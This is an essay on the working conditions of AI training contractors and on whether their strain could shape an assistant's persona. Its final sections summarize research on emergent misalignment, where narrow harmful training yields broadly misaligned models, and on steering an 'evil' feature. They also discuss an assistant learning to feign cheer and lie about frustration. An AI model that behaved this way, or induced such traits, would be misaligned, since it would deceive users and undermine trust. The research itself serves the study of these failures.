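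A flight attendant has to smile, but a rater on Project Lily can feel and look as irritable as he likes, provided he recognizes suitable warmth in the replies. Other jobs do require a performance. Mercor's *Playwright* listing, aimed at dramatists and screenwriters, offered $38 an hour for playing characters and judging whether AI dialogue reflected authentic, emotionally intelligent decisions. The characters are invented, but writing sympathetic demonstrations takes a similar skill.

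On the most stressful of her early projects for Mercor, Katya evaluated what seemed to be real conversations between users and chatbots, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Tasks arrived in bursts, and Dzieza reports that the contractors dropped whatever they were doing and worked as fast as they could until the tasks ran out. Katya sometimes left dinner when a notification came. Judging whether a reply suits a particular person takes patience, but these contractors had to rush to get paid work. It is not known whether the rush made their ratings worse.

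### Labeling harmful text

The best-known investigation of working conditions behind ChatGPT is Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. In late 2021, OpenAI contracted the outsourcing firm Sama to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo reports that the labels went into a detector for toxic text, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT to filter its output. OpenAI also used the work to help remove toxic material from training data. In this job the workers neither wrote ChatGPT's replies nor chose between them, so they could influence which text the filters blocked, but the assistant could not learn a distressed tone by imitating them.

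Perrigo interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers and reviewed payslips and internal documents. He found take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said that its fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Three workers reported quotas of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, whereas Sama put the number at 70. A quota of 250 allows an average of a little over two minutes per passage, compared with nearly eight minutes for a quota of 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words.

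All four workers described being mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They found the counseling unhelpful and said that pressure to produce left little time for it. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. The company canceled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

People whose main job is rating or writing also encounter distressing material. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. A prompt writer at GlobalLogic felt forced to sign. Another contractor there described queues of tasks about suicide and the sexual abuse of children, and said workers got no debriefing afterward and had to ask a lead before leaving a task. Image work can expose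 people to similar material. In Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, the Kenyan labeler Ephantus Kanyugi recalls spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without mental health support.

### Playing a companion

Some people are paid to write affectionate messages, though not necessarily to train AI. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (2025), Michael Geoffrey Asia describes his work in Nairobi as a chat moderator for New Media Services. The job title was misleading, because companies of this kind hire people to conduct romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities. Asia also interviewed seven colleagues for his testimony.

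Asia typically had access to three to five personas at once, such as a 24-year-old student in California or a 30-year-old gay man in Florida. Several moderators could share a persona, so he had to skim the earlier messages before answering and continue in the same voice. He earned $0.05 for each message of a required length. A dashboard counted his messages, and the company also measured response times and user engagement. Moderators who fell behind risked warnings, less work or dismissal. They could not refuse or skip a conversation, and a confidentiality agreement kept Asia from telling his wife what he did.

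Over time he had trouble separating himself from the parts he played. The platform occasionally tested whether its moderators were human. During one test he only had to show that he was a person, but he insisted that he was a real woman and described "my" periods and dating experiences. At home he withdrew from his family and felt that he had no love left to give. This resembles the estrangement from one's own feelings that Hochschild feared for flight attendants.

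According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Asia also developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The chats can't account for all of this. He started them after eight-hour shifts annotating pornography for a data-labeling company, and he was behind on the rent, lying to his wife and acting against his religious beliefs. His case shows how badly this combination can affect a person, but not how much of the harm came from writing tender messages on demand.

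Asia's testimony also doesn't establish that his conversations trained an AI system. His preface describes the work as impersonating and training AI companions, and 404 Media introduces him as the human labor behind AI sex bots, but the evidence he gives is weaker than these descriptions. Users sometimes asked whether he was real, the platform recorded every message, and after reading about AI companions he concluded that the company was probably using him to train them. The company never confirmed it. He also wondered whether customers thought they had bought an AI companion. If so, he was standing in for a machine, whether or not he was training one. His suspicion about training is reasonable, since a developer could use such chats as training data, but he doesn't identify any model that learned from them.

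### People who like the work

Some contractors earn good money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists, but describes even these workers as expendable. Of the four journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed, two earned more from AI work than from journalism and two earned less. Khaleda Khan, one of the two who earned more, corrected unnatural phrasing and tone problems at xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. She could use much of what she had learned as a reporter, and many of her colleagues were writers. xAI did not renew her contract after six months.

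Flexible remote work matters a great deal to people who cannot easily take other jobs. About a third of the respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported a disability, and interviewees said that illness or caring for relatives ruled out a conventional workplace. Some had made friends with colleagues they had never met in person. One rater had become expert at judging a model's accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed the work until her employer changed her tasks without warning. These accounts are consistent with OpenAI's small survey of InstructGPT contractors, in which nearly all respondents said they enjoyed the job.

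Often the same person describes both good and bad conditions. Katya compared her first project, which Mercor paused after two days, to having a real job, but on the next one she was competing for tasks at dinner. The editor who wrote for The Spinoff felt lucky to have a kind and frank team lead, but the company let the lead go two months after the editor joined. Former managers told Dzieza that data companies often attract workers with better treatment and then let conditions worsen as they compete for large contracts. Surveys might therefore find the same team contented in the first month of a project and exhausted six months later. The stage of a project may affect the quality of demonstrations as much as the company that runs it.

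### How far the comparison with service work holds

Employers manage demonstration writers and raters much as they manage service workers. Both groups have rules about tone, targets for speed, close monitoring and little say over their work, though the encounters in their work are less alike. In service jobs, surface acting is more common when demands are high and autonomy is low.

| | Customer service chat | Companion chat | Demonstration writing | Preference rating |
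|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the words | A live customer | A live, paying user | A reviewer, then a model in training | A model produced the replies; the rater sends none |
| Whose voice | The worker's, for the company | An invented person's | The assistant's | None, apart from any critique |
| What the tone rule governs | The worker's messages | The worker's messages | The reply the worker writes | The replies the worker judges |
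| Time available | Moments, while the customer waits | Moments, across several chats | Up to several hours, with a timer | Often minutes |

Contractors who write demonstrations don't face the live customer rudeness that provoked surface acting in the call-center experiments. A contractor may read a cruel or desperate prompt, but nobody is waiting for his answer, and he can vent aloud before writing a condolence. Nobody thanks him for it, either. His immediate audience is a reviewer with a guideline, who can check that a condolence is present more easily than whether it fits the person. That gives the contractor a reason to write easily recognizable sympathy, even when he is rested and well paid.

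A writer's mood should affect the finished text less when there is time to revise, because the writer can replace a careless sentence before anyone sees it. Chat representatives have a little time to do this, and a writer with three hours has much more. Deadlines reduce that time, so revision helps least on the projects that put writers under the most pressure. The editor in The Spinoff sometimes submitted a task with less than a minute left, sweating and with a racing heart. A writer who could lose several hours' pay is unlikely to spend the last minute reconsidering a stock phrase.

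Writing in a character's voice may also protect people, but Asia's testimony is a reason not to assume that it does. He wrote every message as an invented person and still felt that he was lying. Unlike a demonstration writer, he was deceiving real people, who confided in him and paid for his replies. The contractor who writes to the grieving traveler deceives nobody, because the assistant is openly an AI and the traveler may not exist. If deception caused most of Asia's distress, demonstration writers should be spared it. If the cause was having to produce affection for hours at a stretch, they might experience a milder form, at least on projects with many emotional prompts. We can't tell from his account which explanation is right.

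The comparison with emotional labor mostly doesn't fit preference raters, because they don't have to display a feeling to anyone. Their work is more like a quality inspector's than a flight attendant's. Their documented difficulties are short time limits, unclear standards, unpaid waiting and, for some, disturbing material. As developers shift people from writing replies to judging them, haste and fatigue probably become bigger sources of strain than feigning warmth.

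## Whether strain shows in what people write

The best direct evidence that strain changes people's writing comes from hospitals. Emergency physicians write a note about every patient, and their schedules show how much they have been working. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) tested whether a statistical model could predict from a note's text how hard the physician had worked that week.

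They collected records of 129,228 visits to the emergency department of one academic hospital between 2010 and 2012. Sixty physicians wrote the notes, nearly always on the day of the visit. Physicians who had worked at least five of the past seven days, counting the current shift, formed the high-workload group. Those on their first shift in a week formed the low-workload group.

The comparison would be misleading if the groups saw different patients. For example, a physician at the end of a hard week might choose simpler cases, which would change the notes. Hsu and colleagues found no significant difference in the patients' age, sex or race. Of 154 reasons for the visit, such as back pain or a fall, 10 differed significantly in frequency, but chance alone would produce about eight such differences. The patients could still differ in ways that the hospital did not record.

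### What tired physicians wrote

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a text to estimate the probability that it belongs to one of two groups. The features included the note's length, its reading level, and the share of words in categories such as pronouns, emotions and medical terms. Hsu and colleagues also measured how predictable the wording was. For this they used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after training it further on notes from the same hospital. The measure is called perplexity:

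perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wordᵢ | the words before it))

N is the number of words, and p is the probability GPT-2 assigned to each word the physician wrote. If every word had a one-in-four chance, the perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

When the model compared a random high-workload note with a random low-workload note, it gave the high-workload note the higher score 60.1% of the time (a measure known as the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. It classified individual notes correctly 57.2% of the time. The text therefore contains a trace of workload, but it is far too faint to show whether the writer of a particular note was tired.

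Predictability was the strongest single sign, though its correlation with workload was small (−0.092 for the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as text becomes more predictable). High-workload physicians also used fewer insight words, such as "think" and "believe" (−0.090), used "I" less often (−0.070), and used more certainty words, such as "clear" and "never" (0.075). Note length and the share of positive or negative emotion words barely changed.

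Hsu and colleagues suggest that tired physicians may record less about the individual. If a program can guess the wording of one patient's note from notes about other patients, the physician may be seeing that patient in a generic way. The equivalent for the grieving traveler would be a condolence that could have been sent to anyone. But a medical note doesn't need to sound sympathetic, so the study can't show how fatigue affects warmth that writers are required to show.

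### Is it fatigue?

Hsu and colleagues also compared the model's scores with signs of fatigue they had not used to train it, because a link with workload doesn't prove that fatigue is the cause. Notes scored higher on overnight shifts, after a week of irregular starting times, and when the physician had already seen more patients that shift. The comparisons adjusted for differences between physicians, so the results don't just reflect the style of those who worked nights. The version in Nature Communications, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), adds a test on a public collection of hospital records.

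Higher scores also went with worse decisions. Among 1,017 patients whom physicians tested for a heart attack, the share of tests that found one was 17.9% lower for each standard deviation increase in the score (19% in the published version). The number of days the physician had worked showed no such relationship. Hsu and colleagues argue that the score is the better measure of fatigue, because a physician may have slept badly before a first shift or feel fine on a fifth. The score may also partly measure how much thought the physician gave to the patient, whether or not tiredness was the reason.

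The results by race make this second reading hard to dismiss. Notes about Black and Hispanic patients received higher fatigue scores than notes about White patients, although the physicians had not worked more days before seeing them. For Hispanic patients, the gap was nearly four times the average difference between overnight and other shifts. Physicians may have given these patients less individual attention even when rested, or the notes may have differed for some reason unrelated to attention. Either way, a high score doesn't prove that the physician was tired. A demonstration writer could likewise produce generic replies because he has little interest in a certain kind of user.

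### Notes written by a language model

Hsu and colleagues also scored notes written by a language model, which can't be tired, and these scored higher for fatigue than the physicians' notes. The difference is 74% in the published abstract. It is 17% in the abstract of the 2023 preprint, but the preprint's main text already gives 74%, so the larger figure did not come from a later experiment.

In the preprint, the version of GPT-2 that had been further trained on the hospital's notes wrote new text for the section on the history of the patient's illness in 1,471 notes. Hsu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing each word and compared the results with what the physicians had written.

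| Who wrote the history | Predicted fatigue, relative to the mean | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −66% | 1.61 |
| GPT-2, drawing words at random according to their probabilities | +8% | 1.33 |
| GPT-2, always taking the most probable word | +189% | 0.60 |

The 74% appears to be the difference between −66% and +8%, which are both deviations from an average, so it doesn't mean that one score was 1.74 times the other. The same subtraction for the most probable words would give 255. No calculation in the preprint gives 17%, which may be left over from an earlier analysis.

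The histories written by GPT-2 probably scored high for fatigue because their wording was predictable, not because the model had learned to write like a tired physician from tired physicians' notes. Both sets of histories came from the same model, trained on the same notes, so any fatigue in the training data was the same for both. The scores rose from 8% to 189% above the mean only because the researchers changed how the program picked its words. A language model produces words to which it assigns high probability, and the fatigue score mainly detects predictable wording. The researchers also used GPT-2 to measure predictability, so its own text was bound to look predictable.

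Predictable wording thus has at least two causes, a tired writer and an ordinary language model. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?* quotes Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, as warning against AI notes that "look" fatigued. The experiment shows only that the AI notes look that way. Comparing a model trained only on rested physicians' notes with one trained only on tired physicians' would be more informative.

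### Annotators on autopilot

Repetition is another possible trace of strain. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for it among three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students worked through a training batch and then seven more, and the software recorded when they applied each label.

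Agreement among the three students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale corrected for chance where 1 is perfect agreement. The average run of identical labels also lengthened, from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was steady for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with autopilot, meaning that annotators repeat a label without considering each item.

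A change this small could also come from a different mix of tweets. If the tweets came in random order, with the same mix of labels as the finished dataset, a perfectly attentive annotator would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets. In a somewhat more lopsided batch, with 55% of tweets deserving one label, 35% another and 10% a third, the average would be about 1.8. Longer runs therefore suggest inattention only if the mix of tweets stayed about the same.

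The drop in agreement may have had more to do with scheduling than with fatigue. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches were more spread out and coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. Students working at the same time may also have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another. Three students are too few to separate these explanations. Because the students chose labels from a short list, their work is closer to that of preference raters than to that of people who compose replies.

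### Ten empathic replies in a row

An experiment with 300 members of TalkLife, an online platform for peer mental health support, is a closer match to demonstration writing. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave the participants a short lesson in empathy and asked each of them to write supportive replies to ten real posts. The session took about half an hour. Like the contractor answering the traveler, the participants were asked to write sympathetically to someone who would never read the reply, and they knew this.

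About half of them could use an AI program that suggested more empathic sentences, and the rest wrote alone. A separate program rated the empathy in each reply from 0 to 6. Among those who wrote alone, the average score was 26% lower in the last five replies than in the first five. Their overall average was 1.48, which implies a fall from roughly 1.7 to 1.3. Among those who had AI suggestions, the score fell by 5%.

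Sharma and colleagues connect the decline to empathy fatigue, but they did not measure how tired the participants were. The effect of the lesson may have worn off, or participants may have learned how little they could write and still finish. Each person received a random selection of posts, so duller posts at the end probably don't explain the decline. The result makes it plausible that a contractor's thirtieth reply of the day would be less empathic than the first, even without a quota or an abusive manager.

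The protective effect of the AI suggestions is harder to interpret. Participants could insert a suggested sentence with one click, so the score might have held up because the sympathetic sentences came from the program, even if the writers were just as tired.

### Change over months and years

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), an earlier study of TalkLife, followed people for much longer. It covers 235,000 exchanges and three ways a reply can show empathy: expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of what the person is going through, or asking about it. Over three years, supporters' expressions of warmth and concern fell by 36%, while the other two stayed nearly constant. The decline also appeared when the researchers followed people who had joined in the same year, and it held for moderators and for both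 very active and less active members.

The TalkLife volunteers dropped the warm words but showed as much understanding as before, though that was never very much. This is almost the opposite of hollow warmth. Nobody checked their replies for sympathy, so they were free to leave it out. A demonstration writer under a display rule doesn't have that freedom, and the TalkLife data can't show whether that writer would put less effort into reading the prompt instead.

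The measurement may have exaggerated the decline. The program that scored the replies sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" when the rest of the reply was instructions. If experienced supporters moved toward short condolences followed by practical advice, the program would have missed some of their warmth.

Crisis counselors changed in a more encouraging way. In *Finding Your Voice*, Zhang, Filbin and colleagues (2019) followed 3,475 volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a text-message service for people in distress. They trained a simple language model on some of each counselor's conversations and measured how well it predicted the wording of that counselor's other conversations. If counselors fell back on stock phrases as they gained experience, their conversations should have become easier to predict.

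Instead, between their first 20 conversations and their 100th to 120th, 58% of the counselors became more varied across their own conversations, and 73% became more distinct from their peers. They gradually dropped the training course's vocabulary, began to use words like "hey" and "gotcha", and referred more often to specific help such as therapists and apps. Only their goodbyes became slightly more routine, which probably did no harm, since a good way to end one conversation is likely to work for the next.

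The study included only volunteers who had completed at least 120 conversations, about a quarter of all volunteers; the median was 43. It therefore left out anyone who burned out and quit early, and those who stayed could choose their own shifts. Still, the study shows that long practice at writing to distressed people doesn't necessarily make the writing formulaic. Demonstration writers with steady work and some freedom might improve in the same way, but a writer who loses a project after two weeks doesn't have time to.

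Formulaic replies can also come from a lack of skill. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) compared the 40 most successful and 40 least successful of 113 crisis counselors, judging success by whether the people they helped felt better afterward. The researchers took counselors' replies to nearly identical opening messages and counted how many similar replies each one had. The less successful counselors gave more templated replies.

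Both groups worked similar shifts and handled about two conversations at once, so a heavier load does not explain the difference. The more successful counselors also followed some patterns from their training. They were three times as likely to check their understanding with phrases like "that sounds like", but they adapted what followed to the person. A recurring phrase in a set of demonstrations is therefore a poor sign of the writer's attention unless one also reads the rest of the reply.

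### Haste, pay and tone

Fatigue is easy to confuse with haste. Hsu and colleagues found higher scores after a physician had seen more patients, which they treated as evidence of fatigue, and they adjusted for the time of day. But a physician who has seen more patients than usual by a given hour is having a busy shift and may have less time for each note. The higher scores could therefore come partly from time pressure, which contractors also face.

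The students labeling tweets offer some evidence that speed alone does little damage. Their median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but they had not labeled the tweets they disagreed on any faster than the others. They sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. But they set their own pace, and people who speed up because they know the task are in a different position from a writer whose employer has cut his time from eight hours to three and a half.

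None of these studies varied pay or deadlines for the same writing task, so they can't show whether a contractor on $25 an hour writes worse demonstrations than he would on $40, or whether a shorter timer makes his condolences more generic. Sharma and colleagues could give a $5 gift card only to participants who were US citizens or permanent residents, but this difference in pay was not part of the experiment. The contractors' accounts of rushed work make an effect plausible, but they contain no comparison of texts.

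The order of work within a long batch can also affect tone. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) analyzed grading by instructors at a large public university in Canvas, which lists students alphabetically by default. Students whose work came later received lower scores and comments that were more negative and less polite. These students also complained more about their grades, according to the UMSI (2024) account of the study. Grading order seems to be responsible, since KQED reports that the pattern reversed when instructors started from the end of the alphabet.

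The instructors' politeness declined even though they were writing to real people, in their own names, and presumably knew they ought to be civil. Some of the decline may be due to comparison, because an instructor who has seen the same mistake in 40 essays may be more annoyed by it in the forty-first, however rested he is.

### The size of the traces

The change in physicians' wording is real but very small for any one note. If perplexity follows a bell curve in both groups, a correlation of −0.092 means the average high-workload note is about 0.18 standard deviations more predictable than the average low-workload note. Someone who used only predictability to pick the high-workload note from a pair would be right about 55% of the time.

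The effect on a whole dataset would be smaller still. If a quarter of a project's demonstrations came from writers as overworked as these physicians, and overwork affected them in the same way, the dataset's average predictability would shift by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The decline in empathy among TalkLife members would matter more. If every writer's empathy fell as theirs did over ten replies, the average for the whole batch would be 13% below the level of the first five.

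The evidence for detachment is weaker than the evidence for predictable wording and a general loss of expressed empathy. Tired physicians wrote "I" and "think" less often. Hsu and colleagues relate this to research on withdrawal, but a person can also omit "I believe" to save time. No one asked these physicians how they felt about their patients, so the change in their wording can't be compared with the detachment that burnout questionnaires measure.

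Forced cheer, meaning warmth that becomes more effusive as the writer becomes more strained, does not appear in any of these studies. Emotional words stayed level in the physicians' notes. Warmth or politeness declined among the TalkLife members, the instructors, and the participants in the ten-reply experiment, even though those participants had been explicitly told to be empathic. But nobody was going to reject a reply for lacking warmth, as a reviewer with a guideline might. Strained writers who must pass such a review could well use more exclamation marks and write longer apologies, but that is conjecture for now. The measured changes point toward flatter, more generic text.

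## How training turns demonstrations into a persona

Training by imitation raises the probability that a model gives to the words demonstration writers chose. Where writers answer similar prompts in different ways, the model that fits the data best will predict each reply as often as it occurs among them. In effect, it learns a weighted average of the writers:

p(y | x) = Σ_w q_w p_w(y | x)

Here p_w(y | x) is the chance that writer w would answer prompt x with reply y, and q_w is that writer's share of the demonstrations for prompts of this kind. The shares add up to 1.

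Training averages the writers' habits, so it dilutes one person's quirk but preserves a habit they all share. Suppose 40 contractors write equal numbers of demonstrations, and only one of them ever uses the phrase "I completely understand how you feel", which opens 10% of his replies. The model learns to use it in a fortieth of 10%, or 0.25%, of its replies, and few users would notice. But if a guideline or a tight deadline leads all 40 contractors to use it in 10% of their replies, the model's rate is 10% too.

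Working conditions are therefore more likely than individual temperament to affect a model. One contractor's bad week has little effect in a team of 40, but a timer or a rule about warmth usually applies to the whole project. One person can still matter if he writes far more than the others. If the contractor with the stock phrase wrote five times as much as each of his colleagues, his share of the demonstrations would be 5/44, and the model would use the phrase in about 1.1% of its replies. On a project that pays by the task, the fastest writers have the largest share and a good reason to rely on stock phrases.

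The way a developer generates replies can also exaggerate a shared habit. If 60% of demonstrations for bereaved users open with the same condolence, a model that picks openings at random according to their probabilities uses it 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable opening uses it every time.

Averaging also keeps each writer's habits together. If the contractors who use the stock phrase tend to follow it with generic advice, a model's reply that begins with the phrase is more likely than others to do the same, because the opening is a clue to who is writing. When a prompt is unlike any in the training data, such as the grieving traveler's, the result depends on how the model generalizes, which the formula doesn't cover.

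### A style from a thousand examples

A small set of demonstrations can be enough to set a style. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model on only 1,000 examples, without learning from preferences. Many of the example replies came from online forums and how-to guides. The researchers wrote 200 themselves, aiming for a uniform tone and often acknowledging the question before answering it. Human judges rated the model's replies as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then a leading model, in 43% of comparisons.

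Zhou and colleagues proposed in LIMA that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that demonstrations mainly teach it which format and style to use. Developers of current assistants use far more data and many more kinds of training, but LIMA shows how little writing may be needed to set a tone. It used a thousand demonstrations, which 40 contractors could write in a single shift at thirty replies a day, so one bad day could affect the whole set.

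The result also suggests that the model could already write in the style and only needed to learn when to use it. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model how helpful people write, but they may be enough to show it which of the many kinds of people in its pretraining data to imitate.

### Inferring a character from replies

The persona selection model develops this idea. According to Marks and colleagues, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and it begins post-training with a range of possibilities for what the assistant is like. Each training example shifts this range toward characters who would plausibly have given that reply. The assistant therefore becomes more like the sort of person who would write the reply, including in ways the reply does not show.

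In one example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct when people would have used those names. The training data didn't teach it this number. The model had generalized from the bird names to the period they came from.

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to emotional expression. Assistants sometimes express frustration with users, and a developer could respond by training for whatever expression users like best, so that the assistant always sounds eager to help. The researchers warn that training the assistant to reply eagerly to aggressive users could backfire, because it might teach the model that the assistant is frustrated and lying about it. This might make the assistant more deceptive in general, although they hope it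 would extend only to white lies. They have a similar worry about training an otherwise warm assistant to deny having emotions, because a person who behaved that way would seem to be hiding something.

In service-work terms, the developer would be giving the assistant a display rule, and the model would learn a character who does surface acting. The argument would hold even if the writers were happy or there were no demonstrations, since a developer could reward eagerness directly.

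An invented calculation makes the argument more exact. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.3 that the assistant performs cheer whatever it feels, and 0.7 that it shows its reactions openly. An assistant that performs cheer would answer an insult eagerly 80% of the time, and an open one 20% of the time. After one training example in which the assistant answers an insult eagerly, Bayes' rule gives

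P(performs cheer | eager reply) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

A second example, if it is independent of the first, raises the probability to about 0.87.

But these numbers leave out the possibility that the assistant is patient and insults don't bother it. Suppose a patient assistant also replies eagerly 80% of the time, and that patience and performed cheer each start with a probability of 0.3, leaving 0.4 for the open assistant. The probability of performed cheer is then 0.43 after one eager reply and 0.48 after two. It can never exceed 0.5, because patience starts out equally likely and explains eagerness equally well. Eager replies alone therefore don't teach the model that the assistant is hiding anything, unless the model already regards real patience as less likely than pretense.

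The content of the replies could affect whether a model learns the persona of a performer or a patient assistant. Suppose that 60% of a performer's eager replies are generic, compared with 30% of a patient assistant's. Starting from even odds, each eager, generic reply then doubles the odds of a performer over a patient assistant, to 2 to 1 after the first and 4 to 1 after the second. Working conditions could matter here because strained people seem to write flatter, more generic text, and generic warmth may suggest pretense where specific warmth would suggest patience. This is conjecture, since no known experiment has tested whether models generalize differently from generic and specific warmth.

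The traces of strain that researchers have measured are faint, but faint evidence can accumulate if it is consistent. Suppose a tired character writes generic replies 60% of the time and a rested one 50%, and the model initially assigns both equal probability. One reply is almost no evidence, but if every writer is tired, 300 replies make the tired character about 420 times as likely as the rested one. If only a quarter of the writers are tired, 52.5% of the replies are generic. That is closer to the rested character's rate, so 300 replies make the rested character about 22 times as likely as the tired one. If the model settles on one character instead of averaging the writers' habits in proportion, a minority's strain nearly disappears and a majority's strain can determine the result.

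Actual training may not work exactly like updating on evidence. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the persona selection model in which it does, and consider that version somewhat too strong. The persona selection model helps predict how AI models will generalize, and its support comes largely from experiments in which they generalized in surprising ways.

### Narrow training and broad changes

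The best-known of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads it to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original study, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic replies to ordinary prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code framed as educational.

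The educational version matters because it still contained bad code, but with an innocent explanation. Researchers have since turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. They rewrite the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behavior, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising a child for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

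Requiring warmth may cause a similar problem. A contractor writes a condolence because a guideline requires it, but the training example may contain only the user's message and the reply. Without the guideline, the condolence is evidence of the assistant's character rather than of its following instructions. Including the rule in the prompt might change what the model learns. No known study has tested this with contractors' rules about tone.

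In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four openly available models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison models on good advice in the same fields. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another AI model scored the answers. The models trained on harmful advice gave coherent but misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The comparison models did so at most 0.42% of the time, or in one answer out of 240.

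Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what had changed inside the models. These tools break a model's internal activity into features that tend to respond to recognizable kinds of text. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to character. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and features for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became less active. Training on bad advice had therefore also changed features connected with tone and sympathy.

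Some of these features could also cause misbehavior directly. The researchers artificially strengthened a feature linked to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant in a model trained only on good advice. The model then gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of the harmful training had produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

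These results may not apply to demonstrations that people write. According to Vetter and colleagues, AI models wrote all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They therefore searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that either the format of a reply or the phrasing of AI text is important.

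Contractors' demonstrations are formatted as replies but aren't phrased like AI text, unless the writers use chatbots. If the AI-written examples shaped the model's character through their format, what contractors write may shape it in much the same way. But if the phrasing caused the effect, we can learn little about human writers from these experiments.

The harmful examples were also far more consistent than any signs of strain researchers have found in people's writing. Every answer in the harmful datasets was meant to contain bad advice, while the wording of a physician's note is only weakly related to that physician's workload. A model might therefore generalize from a thousand dangerous answers but learn nothing in particular from a thousand condolence messages that are slightly duller than usual.

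Researchers also disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is and what causes it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in reply length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could move the models back and forth between good and bad behavior. Superficial features of demonstrations, which haste could easily alter, may therefore affect a model without revealing anything about the writer's character.

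*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of harmful training. The training might shift the assistant toward a worse character, as the persona selection model predicts, or damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. Such damage would tell us little about how models learn from well-written replies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the first account with experiments that intervened on the model's internal representations of personas, which existed before the harmful training. Blocking these representations kept the misbehavior from returning, even in a second pass through the training data.

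### Traits inside the model

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to measure changes in particular traits of a model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they instructed a model to be evil, instructed it to be kind, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. This difference, called a persona vector, is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states that corresponds to the trait.

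Marks and colleagues report that this worked for several traits, including sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Adding a trait's vector to the model's internal activity, which researchers call steering, brought out that trait. Training data and instructions or examples in a prompt could also shift the model along the same directions. This matters for the persona selection model because it suggests that training and prompting can work through the same internal representation of character.

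Much of that representation seems to exist before contractors contribute anything. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from a model at successive points in its training. The vectors formed early in pretraining, and even the early ones could steer the finished assistant. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the traits appeared. It suppressed them most during direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model using labels that mark which reply is preferred. If other models behave the same way, people who choose between replies may have more influence than demonstration writers over which traits an assistant suppresses.

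Research on emotion suggests the same. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion could be detected from the internal activity of base models, which have only been pretrained, as accurately as from that of versions trained to follow instructions. Post-training rearranged the representations of emotion but did not create them.

Lu and colleagues found a related direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It indicates how much a model is behaving as an AI assistant, and steering a model away from the assistant end seems to make it stop identifying as one. Marks and colleagues explain that the assistant is close to helpful, professional human characters on this axis, and that the axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent such people. Professionals who deal with the public usually follow display rules of their own, so a model could acquire some professional pleasantness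 from them, regardless of what its contractors wrote.

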